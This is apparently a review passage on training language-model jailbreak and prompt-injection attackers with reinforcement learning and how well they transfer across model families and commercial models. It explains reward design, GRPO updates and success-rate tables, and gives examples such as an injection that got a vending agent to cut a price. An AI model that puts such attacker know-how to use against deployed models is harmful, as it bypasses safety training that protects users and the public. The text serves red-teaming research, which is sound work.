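# Transfer of reinforcement-learned jailbreak attackers to new and defended language models

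## What is a trained jailbreak attacker, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as help with writing malware or making a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Developers want to find jailbreaks before anyone else does, so they attack their own models, which is called red teaming. People can write the attacks by hand, or a program can search case by case for a prompt that works. Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write the prompts. Each prompt it writes gets a score, and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring prompts more likely.

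A jailbreak attacker is a model trained to jailbreak another model, called the target. An attacker trained against one target may learn something general about how language models fail, or only the quirks of that target. The attacker transfers if it also succeeds against a target that played no part in its training.

### The training loop

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the loop for jailbreaks that run over several messages. The attacker reads a harmful request that the target ought to refuse, then writes a prompt. The target, whose weights stay fixed, answers. A judge, here a classifier built to recognise harmful answers, reads the request and the answer and gives a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the attack counts as a success and the conversation ends. Otherwise, the attacker reads the reply and writes another message,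 up to a limit of five in most of the paper's experiments. Other attackers get a single message, so the loop ends after the first score. The attacker does not have to be a large model; He and colleagues trained one with about three billion parameters on 520 harmful requests.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains its attacker using only the target's responses, without access to the target's weights or output probabilities. So in principle anyone who can send prompts to a commercial model can train an attacker against it.

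Reward schemes vary considerably. Yin and colleagues give 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) got its best results with three levels: 1 for a success, 0 for a properly formatted attack that fails, and −0.2 for output so badly formatted that no attack can be read from it. For jailbreak tasks, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes OpenAI's internal attacker, scores how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The choice matters because the attacker will learn whatever earns a high score, including behavior nobody wanted. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and merely ask for it to be translated or reworked, since the answer would look harmful but give the user nothing new. Judges can also give the same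 answer very different scores, so an attacker is partly fitted to its judge as well as to its target.

Once the scores are in, a policy-gradient update changes the attacker. "Policy" is the term for the attacker's habits of choosing one word after another, as its weights fix them. The update raises the probability of text that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of text that scored worse. Something has to supply the "expected", and a common choice is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. Attempt *i*, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

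Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. Say the attacker writes eight prompts for one request and two of them work. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one of the eight works, that one gets +2.65 and the others −0.38. A rare success therefore pulls harder on the weights than a common one. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing, which is why training against a very strong target may never get started.

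Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. To limit the update, clipping removes the incentive to shift a token's probability far in one step, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting from a reference copy of itself.

GPT-Red differs from this setup in one respect. Wallace and colleagues train many defending models at the same time as the attacker, so the attacker's targets change as it learns.

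### Counting successes

Studies report an attack success rate, usually as ASR@k, which is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A test case is typically one harmful request. ASR@1 is the average chance that a single attempt works.

Allowing more attempts per case raises the measured success rate even if the attacker is no better. If attempts on a case are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which reaches roughly 60% over 90 attempts.

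They also warn that the formula holds for one request at a time and that requests differ in difficulty. Two imaginary attackers, both with an ASR@1 of 20%, show how much this matters. The first has a 20% chance on every request, so its ASR@10 is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The second always succeeds on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest, so its ASR stays at 20% after ten tries or a thousand.

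Real benchmarks fall in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the growth of success over repeated attempts to how single-attempt success rates are distributed across problems, especially how many problems have a tiny but nonzero rate. ASR@10 therefore can't be calculated from ASR@1 alone, and a ranking should not compare one study's ASR@1 with another's ASR@10. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this kind of mistake to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

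A query is one call to the target, and a single attempt can include several. One attempt by He and colleagues' attacker can take five queries, and GPT-Red can try many drafts on the target before it submits the one that counts.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Much of the 2026 work on trained attackers, including *Climbing the Hill* and most of *GPT-Red*, concerns prompt injection, which is related to jailbreaking but different from it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, and the harm usually lies in what the answer contains. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by planting text in a web page, email or other material the model reads. The harm falls on that user, for example through leaked data, deleted files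 or unauthorised messages. Wallace and colleagues call this the indirect form. They add a direct form, in which a lower-priority message, such as the user's, is meant to override the instructions of the system or the developer.

To resist a jailbreak, a model has to detect that the requested content is harmful, even though the person asking is entitled to give it instructions. Resisting an injection instead depends on detecting that the text carries no authority, since the task itself may be harmless. In one test, GPT-Red got an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to mark an expensive item down to fifty cents. Cutting a price is a legitimate action, but this instruction came from a source with no authority to give it.

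Developers also defend against the two attacks separately. They use refusal training against jailbreaks, and against prompt injection they train models to prioritize instructions by their source. The rewards differ too, because a program can check whether the forbidden action took place in many injection tasks, while scoring a jailbreak requires judging how harmful the answer is.

A result on prompt injection is indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the training loop is the same and the update is often the same. If reinforcement learning can produce an injection attacker that works on unfamiliar models, it is reasonable to think it can produce a jailbreak attacker that does too. The success rates may not carry over, since an attacker that gets most of its injections past a model could still fail to jailbreak it on every request it normally refuses.

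### What exactly carries over

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreaking method as a process that takes a system, a set of harmful prompts and a judge, and produces attacks. An attack is direct if it is tested on the same system used to build it, and a transfer attack if it is tested on a different one. When the attacker is a trained model, what is transferred can be the finished prompts, the attacker itself, or the attacker as a starting point for more training.

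Replay means sending an attacker's finished prompts, unchanged, to another target. A successful replay shows that the two targets share a particular weakness, but a failed one shows little, because the attacker may be able to write other prompts that would have worked. In a prompt-injection experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defending models with frozen weights, then tried the attacks it had found against each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always carry over, which the researchers took as a sign that the attacker had learned to probe each model and fit its attack to what it found.

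In policy transfer, the attacker's weights stay frozen and it writes new prompts for a target absent from its training. Success here says more, since it means that whatever the training put into the weights is not tied to one model. Yin and colleagues took an attacker whose training had ended on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and pointed it at Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, on a benchmark of 560 prompt-injection cases. Its ASR@1 was 14.2% and its ASR@10 was 35.5%. (Had every case carried the same 14.2% chance, ten independent tries would have given about 78%, so the successes must have clustered in some of the cases.)

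Such a figure is meaningful only when compared with the same model's score before training, which in this case was 0.1% and 0.2%. But on the jailbreak benchmarks of He and colleagues, the untrained model already had an average ASR@1 of 29% across three targets, so a transferred attacker that scored 29% there would have given no evidence that its training had transferred.

An attacker with frozen weights can still learn about a new target during the attack. A multi-turn attacker reads each reply before it writes again, and GPT-Red can test drafts on the target. A good result may therefore come as much from this feedback as from anything carried over from training. The attacker of Yin and colleagues, by contrast, writes its ten prompts without seeing how the target responds.

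Continued training starts from the old attacker and trains it further on the new target. With further training against Muse-Spark-1.2, the same attacker went from 14.2% to 61.9% in ASR@1 and from 35.5% to 82.3% in ASR@10. This shows that the old attacker was a useful starting point, but not that it was already good against the new target, since even a low success rate gives the training update some signal, as long as it is above zero. The relevant comparison is the same training starting from an untrained attacker, which would have had very little signal because its baseline success rate was 0.2% over ten tries.

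### New goals, and attacks that are not transfer

An attacker can be tested on new harmful goals as well as new targets. Most studies use test requests that the attacker did not see in training, but these tend to be of the same kinds as the training requests. Padmakumar and colleagues held out whole kinds of misbehaviour. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for probing language models, trained an eight-billion-parameter attacker on some of them and tested it on the others.

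On the goals used in training, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, against 33.89% for the same model without training. On the held-out goals, it succeeded 29.35% of the time, against 20.87% without training. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals. Training therefore raised the success rate by 8 to 17 percentage points on held-out goals, compared with 51 points on the training goals.

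The drop from 85% to 29.35% probably overstates how much worse the attacker does on held-out goals. A language model judged success on the training goals, while garak's detectors, which look for specific patterns, judged the held-out ones. Automatically rewriting the instructions had also changed some of the held-out goals, and every attacker scored zero on those. Still, success on some held-out goals peaked before training ended, and the researchers suspect that the attacker had begun to overfit to the training goals after one pass through the data.

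An attacker can transfer to new targets but not to new goals, or the reverse. If a study changes both at once, and perhaps the judge as well, readers cannot tell which change caused any drop in attack success.

Nasr and colleagues call an attack adaptive when someone has adjusted it to the specific defence under test, with a large budget for doing so. One of their methods trains an attacker much like those above, using GRPO to update its weights on feedback from the defended model. With this and other methods, they bypassed twelve published defences, most with success rates above 90%. These results don't show transfer, because they optimised the attacker against the same system they tested it on.

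An adaptive attack tests how well a defence withstands someone trying to break that specific defence, while a transfer test measures what an attacker can do against a system it was not built for. The two are easy to confuse, but a defence that stops a transferred attacker may still fall to an adaptive one. Continued training involves both transfer and adaptation. The attacker's head start comes from transfer, but its final success rate is that of an attacker optimised against the target.

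### Who wants a transferable attacker

Developers are among those who want attackers that transfer. In a post about its Atlas browser agent, OpenAI calls finding new injection attacks a prerequisite for building defences against them, and says it trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to find them. An attacker that works on only one model has to be trained again for the next, which takes money and time. Wallace and colleagues want a "drop-in" red-teamer for any target and any setting, including OpenAI models that do not exist yet. A developer with such a red-teamer could test a new model as soon as it is ready, well before release. It could also train on the successful attacks, as OpenAI has done with GPT-Red and its precursors since GPT-5.2.

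Transfer is also useful to people with malicious intent. As Yin and colleagues point out, someone attacking a commercial application may not know which model it runs on. They may also be unable to query that model thousands of times. If a trained attacker transfers, neither obstacle matters much, because an outsider could train it against an open-weight model on their own hardware and use it on the real target only at the end. The target's provider would see none of the failed attempts made during training.

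## Does an attacker trained on one model work on other model families?

A model family is a set of models that one developer builds in similar ways and usually releases under one name, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Models in a family often share training data and safety training, so an attacker that beats one Qwen model may well beat another. Success against a different developer's model is better evidence that the attacker has learned something general.

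Two studies give full tables of results for attackers trained against one model and then tested on the others with their weights frozen. Both studies train the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as the attacker on the same 520 harmful requests, and let it read each of the target's replies before writing its next message. Both judge the attacks with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. But they count tries differently and test on partly different requests, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

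### Four attackers and four targets

*TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained separate attackers against four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. The main reward is the harmfulness of the last answer in the conversation. That reward alone doesn't show which earlier messages helped, so *TROJail* added two smaller rewards for individual messages. One depends on how harmful the immediate reply is and drops to zero if the target refuses. The other depends on how close the reply is in meaning to the original request. Against Gemma, these two rewards raised the attacker's average success rate from 65.4% to 77.8%.

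The test used 543 requests from the HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench benchmarks. The attacker had three tries at each request, so the results are attack success rates at three tries (ASR@3). The table below shows the average rate across the three benchmarks, in per cent, for each pairing of attacker and target model.

| Attacker trained against | On Llama-3.1-8B | On Gemma-2-9B | On Qwen2.5-7B | On Mistral-7B |
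|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 71.2 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.3 | 77.8 | 92.1 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 67.6 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 | 40.2 | 85.3 | 94.3 |

Every attacker had some success on every target model, and a few did as well on another model as the attacker trained on it. The Gemma-trained attacker scored 92.1% on Qwen, nearly the same as the Qwen-trained attacker, and did slightly better on Mistral than the Mistral-trained attacker.

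Xiong and colleagues average each attacker's success rate over the three target models it had not trained on. The Gemma-trained attacker averages 84.55% and the Llama-trained one 82.22%, compared with 72.93% for the Qwen-trained attacker and 55.86% for the Mistral-trained one. The Gemma- and Llama-trained attackers also have the lowest success rates against the models they trained on, so the researchers conclude that training against a more robust model makes an attacker transfer better.

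A good part of the gap arises because the four averages cover different targets. Each average excludes the model the attacker was trained on. The Llama-trained attacker's average therefore covers both easy models, Qwen and Mistral, and one hard model, while the Qwen-trained attacker's covers one easy model and both hard ones. The Qwen-trained attacker would have the lower average even if the two attackers were equally good.

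A fairer comparison uses only the targets that neither attacker trained on. For the Llama-trained and Qwen-trained attackers, these are Gemma and Mistral, where the attackers average 79.6% and 80.2% respectively, so the nine-point advantage of training on Llama disappears. On Llama and Mistral, which neither the Gemma-trained nor the Qwen-trained attacker trained on, the Gemma-trained attacker's lead shrinks from almost 12 points to about 5.

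Even on shared targets, the Mistral-trained attacker trails each of the others by 15 to 22 points, and nearly all of that gap comes from its results on Llama and Gemma. The table is therefore good evidence that training on a very easy target can produce an attacker that does poorly on hard ones, but much weaker evidence that transfer keeps improving as the training target gets harder.

### How much would an untrained attacker manage?

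The table has no row for the same model without training, but He and colleagues tested untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the same instructions that Xiong and colleagues gave their attacker. Given three tries, the untrained model succeeded on 76.1% of He and colleagues' HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B and 40.9% against Llama-3.1-8B. On JailbreakBench, it succeeded on 70.9% and 45.5%, respectively.

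This makes the high scores on Qwen less impressive. The Mistral-trained attacker's 86.3% on HarmBench is only about ten points above the untrained model's score. Training may not have helped it on Llama, where it scored 45.3% on HarmBench and 34.5% on JailbreakBench, a little above the untrained model on one benchmark and below it on the other. The Gemma-trained attacker scored 71.3% and 61.8% on Llama, far enough above the untrained scores to show that some of what it learned transferred.

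The comparison is rough, because He and colleagues used 159 of the HarmBench requests rather than 200 and may have sampled the attacker's messages differently. Either difference could explain a gap of five points, but almost certainly not a gap of thirty.

The judge introduces some uncertainty too. Xiong and colleagues checked its verdicts against those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 answers from each of three request sets, and the two agreed on 82% to 95% of them. They also had other models re-judge one set of attacks. The success rate was 84.5% with the original classifier, 82.5% with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 89% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 99.5% with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba. Differences of a few points between cells of the table therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

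### Dividing the credit among the messages

TRACE, a method from He et al., also addresses the problem of having a single reward for a whole conversation. Ordinary GRPO gives every message in a successful conversation the same advantage, including messages that made no difference.

To find out which earlier exchanges mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time from successful conversations and had the target answer the final message again. In 47.1% of cases the answer was no longer harmful, so the missing exchange had been necessary. When they did the same with failed conversations, the outcome changed only 5.9% of the time.

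TRACE uses this test during training. The more the harmfulness score falls when an exchange is missing, the more credit that exchange gets. For message *t* in conversation *i*, the advantage becomes

Aᵢ,ₜ = mᵢ,ₜ · Aᵢ + pᵢ,ₜ

where Aᵢ is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole conversation, m is a multiplier for the message and p is a penalty if the target refused it. The multipliers in a conversation average 1, so they move credit around without adding any. Suppose a successful four-message conversation has an advantage of +1.73 and its messages get multipliers of 1.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 1. Before any refusal penalty, their advantages are then about 2.77, 1.38, 1.04 and 1.73, where plain GRPO would have given each of them 1.73.

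Failed conversations need another rule because they contain no harmful answer that could become less harmful. This rule compares each message with a profile of the messages that successful attacks on the same target used at that stage, and assigns more blame to messages that differ more from it. The researchers get the profile by first training an ordinary GRPO attacker against the target. This matters for transfer because information about one particular model enters the training through both the reward and the profile.

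Each addition to plain GRPO raised ASR@1 on the attacker's own target. Averaged over three targets, ASR@1 rose from 72.4% with plain GRPO to 77.5% with credit divided in successful conversations, 81.6% with the rule for failures added, and 85.0% with the refusal penalty added.

### The TRACE transfer table

He et al. trained one attacker each against Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI that they ran at its low reasoning setting. They trained a fourth attacker against Llama and gpt-oss together. They tested on HarmBench, JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak, another collection of harmful requests. The table shows ASR@1 in per cent, averaged over the three benchmarks, and includes the untrained model.

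| Attacker trained against | On Qwen2.5-7B | On Llama-3.1-8B | On gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.0 | 23.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9 | 41.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 78.4 | 51.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b | 89.6 | 87.4 | 84.3 |

Every trained attacker beat the untrained model on every target, so training transferred in every direction, but the amount varied widely. The attacker trained on gpt-oss scored 86.5% on Qwen but only 57.4% on Llama (56.0% on HarmBench alone, the figure He and colleagues highlight). The attacker trained on Qwen scored 90.9% on Qwen but just over 40% on both of the other models.

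Because Qwen is easier to attack than Llama, transfer can be measured as a share of the improvement that training directly against the target gives. Training against Qwen raises ASR@1 on Qwen from 43.0% to 90.9%, a gain of 48 points. The Llama-trained attacker gets 44 of those points, or 92%, without having been trained against Qwen. On Llama, the Qwen-trained attacker gets 18 of the 55 points that training against Llama gives, or 33%. In this table, the Llama-trained attacker therefore transfers better, and Qwen being easier to attack doesn't fully explain the difference.

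Transfer between the two harder models, gpt-oss and Llama, is intermediate. The gpt-oss-trained attacker gets 62% of the possible gain on Llama, and the Llama-trained attacker gets 51% on gpt-oss.

Like Xiong and colleagues, He and colleagues interpret their table as showing that harder training targets lead to better transfer. They also rely on averages over unseen models: 42.05% for the Qwen-trained attacker, 69.10% for the Llama-trained one and 71.95% for the gpt-oss-trained one. The same objection applies, since only the Qwen-trained attacker's average includes two hard models. The gaps are smaller when two attackers are compared on the same unseen model. The gpt-oss-trained attacker beats the Qwen-trained one by 16 points on Llama, and the Llama-trained attacker beats the Qwen-trained one by 8 points on gpt-oss. These differences are meaningful, but much smaller than the 27 to 30 points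 between the averages.

### The effect of the refusal penalty

He and colleagues trained attackers with and without a penalty for messages that the target refuses. With the penalty, the Qwen-trained attacker's success rate rose from 88.5% to 92.1% on Qwen itself but fell from 66.2% to 41.4% on gpt-oss-20b. Similarly, the success rate of an attacker trained on Google's Gemma-3-27B rose from 76.5% to 83.9% on Gemma but fell from 68.8% to 48.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 70.2% to 31.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

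These changes come from one term in the reward, yet they are as large as most of the differences between training targets, so it matters which version produced each row of the table. The Qwen-trained attacker's home scores are identical to those of the version with the penalty, but the home scores of the Llama-trained and gpt-oss-trained attackers match neither version exactly.

If the table had included the Qwen-trained attacker without the penalty, that attacker would presumably have scored around 66% on gpt-oss, well ahead of the Llama-trained attacker's 51%, and the ranking on that target would have reversed. Harder targets could plausibly teach more transferable attacks, but this table can't show whether they do, because the attackers weren't all trained with the same reward.

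An attacker's score on the model it was trained against is therefore a poor guide to how well it transfers. Of the two versions, the one that scored better on Qwen does far worse on other models. He and colleagues recommend leaving the penalty out when the attacker has to work on more than one model, and they left it out when they trained the attacker on two targets.

### Training on two targets

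That two-target attacker has the best results in the study. It averaged 89.60% on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from a family absent from its training. The figure drops only slightly, to about 87%, when the judge is GPT-4o or LlamaGuard 4, a safety classifier from Meta.

However, training on a single target is enough for most of that success. The attackers trained on Llama alone and on gpt-oss alone scored 87.0% and 86.5% on Qwen, so the second target added about three points. He and colleagues put the uncertainty of the two-target attacker's scores on Qwen at roughly three points either way on the two larger benchmarks and seven on JailbreakBench, which has only 55 requests. Those margins don't include variation between repeated training runs, so the three-point gain could easily be due to chance.

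Qwen was also the easiest of the three models to transfer to. A more demanding test would train on Qwen and Llama together and hold out gpt-oss, or train on Qwen and gpt-oss and hold out Llama. The existing table shows that two-target training is good for the two targets involved. On Llama, the combined attacker scored 87.4%, nine points more than the attacker that trained on Llama alone. (The missing refusal penalty may play some part in that as well.)

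### From open models to commercial ones

He and colleagues also tested their attackers on commercial models from OpenAI and Google, using only the 159 HarmBench requests and the HarmBench classifier. Each cell gives ASR@1, then ASR@3, in per cent.

| Attacker trained against | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.1 / 89.3 | 71.1 / 87.4 | not reported | not reported |
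| Gemma-3-27B | not reported | not reported | 68.8 / 83.0 | 70.2 / 85.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b | 79.0 / 92.5 | 74.8 / 88.7 | 79.7 / 89.9 | 77.8 / 89.3 |

A three-billion-parameter attacker trained against open-weight models succeeded on most requests at the first try against four commercial models from OpenAI and Google. The companies have since replaced all four, and success on the older models doesn't imply success on the newer ones.

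The researchers treat GPT-4o and gpt-oss as one family and Gemini and Gemma as another, because the same company made both models in each pair. They suggest that attackers transfer better within a family, and the Qwen results offer some support. The attacker trained on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 87.8% on that model, 70.7% on the 14-billion version, 67.3% on the 32-billion version and 64.2% on the 72-billion version. On the same requests, it scored only 45.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and 43.2% on gpt-oss-20b, both much smaller than the largest Qwen.

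But the untrained attacker also succeeded about twice as often against Qwen2.5-7B as against Llama or gpt-oss. If the whole Qwen family is easier to attack, any attacker would do better against it, whether or not the attacker is related to the target. Testing either the untrained attacker or the Llama-trained one on Qwen2.5-72B would help separate the two explanations.

On the Gemini models, however, the attacker trained on Llama and gpt-oss beat the one trained on Gemma by 11 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 8 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemma is related to Gemini. Judging by the scores, neither attacker had the refusal penalty, so the penalty can't explain the gap. Some other aspect of the training, perhaps its variety, evidently matters more than being related to the target.

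The two-target attacker's results on Gemini are the clearest evidence in the commercial table on whether attackers transfer between model families, because its training used no Google model. Its results on GPT-4o are slightly less clear evidence, because one of its two training targets came from OpenAI.

He et al. give more prominence to a different pair of success rates for this attacker, 96.7% on GPT-4o and 93.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike the figures in the table, these allow five tries per request and use LlamaGuard 4 instead of the HarmBench classifier as the judge. The attacker's success rate on GPT-4o is therefore 74.8%, 88.7% or 96.7%, depending on how success is measured. The 74.8% figure is the right one to compare with the open-model tables.

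The choice of judge can substantially change the measured success rate. For the same two-target attacker on Llama-3.1-8B, the average is 87.4% with the HarmBench classifier and 69.4% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had stricter instructions and counted an answer only if it got the top harmfulness score and directly addressed the original request. The attacker had also trained on the HarmBench classifier's scores, so it may have learned to score well on that classifier in particular. A stricter judge would quite possibly lower the results on commercial models by a similar amount.

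The attacker repeatedly failed on some requests. On both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it failed all three tries on about a tenth of requests. If the tries had been independent, it would have failed all three on fewer than 2%.

He and colleagues report the untrained model's success rate on the three open targets but not on these four, so it isn't clear how much of the 70-odd per cent success rate comes from training. Neither this study nor *TROJail* tested any of Anthropic's Claude models.

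### Older attackers on a newer target

He and colleagues report two more transfer results in their comparisons with other methods, although they don't present them that way. They downloaded two attackers that other groups had trained and ran them, without further tuning, against the same three open models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b after both attackers had appeared, so neither can have been trained against it.

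Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to write single messages, averaged about 3% ASR@1 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 43% on Qwen2.5-7B and 31% on Llama-3.1-8B. Siren, which attacks over several conversation turns, averaged 65% on gpt-oss-20b, but it learned from worked examples and from comparisons between better and worse messages, which isn't quite reinforcement learning in the sense used so far.

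Jailbreak-R1 more likely failed on gpt-oss-20b because the model resists single-message attacks than because reinforcement learning transfers badly. Two methods that search for single-message attacks without training an attacker also stayed below 6% on this model. Siren's result is higher than the 51% of the TRACE attacker trained on Llama, so a simpler training method can transfer at least as well as a more elaborate one.

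### Attacks written in advance

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, trained an attacker that writes all its messages for a conversation before the target answers any of them. The target then receives the messages one by one, and its replies don't change them.

The attacker first learns from its own output to produce complete conversations in a usable format without refusing the task. It is then trained using GRPO, with a reward based on the target's final answer. The reward is the average of the answer's risk and detail scores, multiplied by a relevance score for how well it matches the original request. An answer with the highest possible risk and detail scores but a relevance score of 0.2 therefore gets a reward of 0.2. The researchers multiply by relevance because long conversations tend to drift towards a related but harmless subject.

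In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B is both the model trained as the attacker and the target it trains against. Feng and colleagues report an average ASR@1 of 80.1% over three targets on AdvBench, the collection that supplied the training requests in the other two studies. At most one of the three was the training target, so at least two of the results in that average involve transfer. An attacker evidently doesn't need access to the target's replies to work on a new model.

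The study also defines a transfer score, which measures something different from the tables above. Conversations that succeeded on one model are replayed against another, and the score is the percentage that succeed again. If 80 of 100 conversations work on the source model and 40 of those 80 also work on the target, the transfer score is 50%, although only 40 of the original 100 requests succeeded on both. Conversations that failed on the source are excluded, even if they would have worked on the target. The score can therefore be higher or lower than the success rate of an attacker that writes new messages for the target.

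Replaying messages on another model is a fairer test when the attacker wrote them in advance. The attackers from Xiong and colleagues and He and colleagues instead write their later messages in response to what one particular target said, so those messages may no longer make sense when another model has replied differently.

He and colleagues quote an ASR@1 of 39% for *SEMA* on gpt-oss-20b, using HarmBench with the HarmBench classifier and up to five messages. They compare this with 82.4% for TRACE, but caution that the comparison isn't controlled. The TRACE attacker that scored 82.4% trained against gpt-oss-20b itself, whereas the main *SEMA* attacker trained on Llama. The TRACE attacker that also trained on Llama scored 49.9% against gpt-oss-20b on the same benchmark. On that comparison, the difference between the methods falls from about 43 points to 11, and most of TRACE's apparent advantage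 comes from training on the target.

### Transfer without training a language model

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, leave the language model that writes the attacks unchanged and use reinforcement learning to train a tiny separate network that chooses the model's instructions. The smallest version of this network has 2,201 weights.

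The instructions come from a library of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet. Combining one request with two tactics already gives more than eight trillion possibilities, far too many to try. In each round, the network predicts how likely each of 500 random combinations is to succeed. The system then picks one, the language model writes an attack from it, and a judge scores the target's answer. The network uses that score to update its predictions.

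Choosing a combination is a bandit problem, in which the system repeatedly chooses among options and learns their payoffs only by trying them. If it always picked the combination with the best predicted reward, it would keep returning to familiar ones. The system therefore uses Thompson sampling. For each combination, it estimates an expected reward μ and an uncertainty σ, then draws a score from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. It picks the combination with the highest score. This sometimes selects a combination with a mediocre prediction but high uncertainty, and the network learns from the outcome.

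Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds against each of three models. Choosing combinations at random succeeded in 25.2% of rounds against Mistral-7B, 8.8% against Llama-3-70B and 18.3% against Llama-3.3-70B. The version of the network that most favours known successes succeeded in 56.7%, 45.0% and 55.8% of rounds, in the same order.

All of those rates are for the target that the network was learning from at the time. The method reportedly still substantially outperforms random combination when transferred to another model. The network's preferences about which kinds of request and tactic go together are what transfer, since the attack writer was never adapted to any target.

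These success rates aren't comparable with those from the other studies, because here the network also chooses the harmful requests. A benchmark fixes them in advance, so the attacker has to deal with the hard ones too. This network can raise its success rate by finding better tactics or by choosing requests that the target is more likely to answer, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. A bias towards easy requests might transfer quite well, because many of the same requests are probably borderline for different models, but it would be little evidence of an ability to overcome refusals.

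### The targets that hold out

The results of Xiong and colleagues and He and colleagues match most clearly on Qwen2.5-7B, where every attacker trained on another model succeeded on at least 85% of requests. One study allowed three tries per request and the other allowed one. In both studies, attackers transferred better from Llama to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama, with success rates of 87.5% versus 58.5% with three tries and 87.0% versus 41.3% with one.

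Llama-3.1-8B is the target that most consistently limits attackers trained on other models. The two tables show results against it for five such attackers, two trained on Qwen (one in each study) and one each on Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss. The best three-try result was 66.3%, from the Gemma-trained attacker, 14 points below the Llama-trained attacker. The best one-try result was 57.4%, from the gpt-oss-trained attacker, 21 points below the Llama-trained attacker. An attacker trained on both Llama and gpt-oss succeeded on 87.4% of requests at the first try, so Llama is not especially safe.

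The evidence on gpt-oss-20b is thinner but looks similar. The Llama-trained TRACE attacker reached 51% and the main *SEMA* attacker 39%, while Siren and the Qwen-trained attacker without the refusal penalty both reached around 66%. Attackers trained on gpt-oss scored 80% or more. On both models, an attacker trained on another model family usually does much better than an untrained one, but an attacker trained against the target model itself is likely to do much better still.

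## Does an attacker keep working on newer and stronger models?

An attacker can only train against a model that it sometimes beats. An untrained attacker succeeded at least a fifth of the time against each of the three open models that He and colleagues attacked, so training could begin at once. Untrained attackers hardly ever succeed against the stronger commercial models of 2026, at least on prompt injection, so an attacker needs some skill carried over from weaker or older models before it can start training on them.

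### The cold-start problem

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and nothing from a group that all succeed. Yin and colleagues call a group of attempts informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. When each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability s, the chance of an informative group is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

where (1 − s)^K is the chance that all K attempts fail and s^K is the chance that they all succeed.

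With K = 16, about 56% of groups are informative if one attempt in twenty succeeds (s = 0.05). If one in a thousand succeeds (s = 0.001), only 1.6% are, so the attacker needs about 63 groups, or roughly 1,000 attempts, to get one informative group. If s is zero, it never learns. This is the cold-start problem. The formula is symmetric, so an attacker that succeeds 95% of the time also gets only 56% informative groups. A very easy target therefore stops being useful for training once the attacker nearly always succeeds.

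Even a better training algorithm needs at least one successful attack to learn from. The one that Yin and colleagues used gives extra weight to rare successes. In an earlier test on a weaker OpenAI model, it reached an ASR@1 of 95%, compared with 11% for plain GRPO.

### Getting a foothold on GPT-5.6

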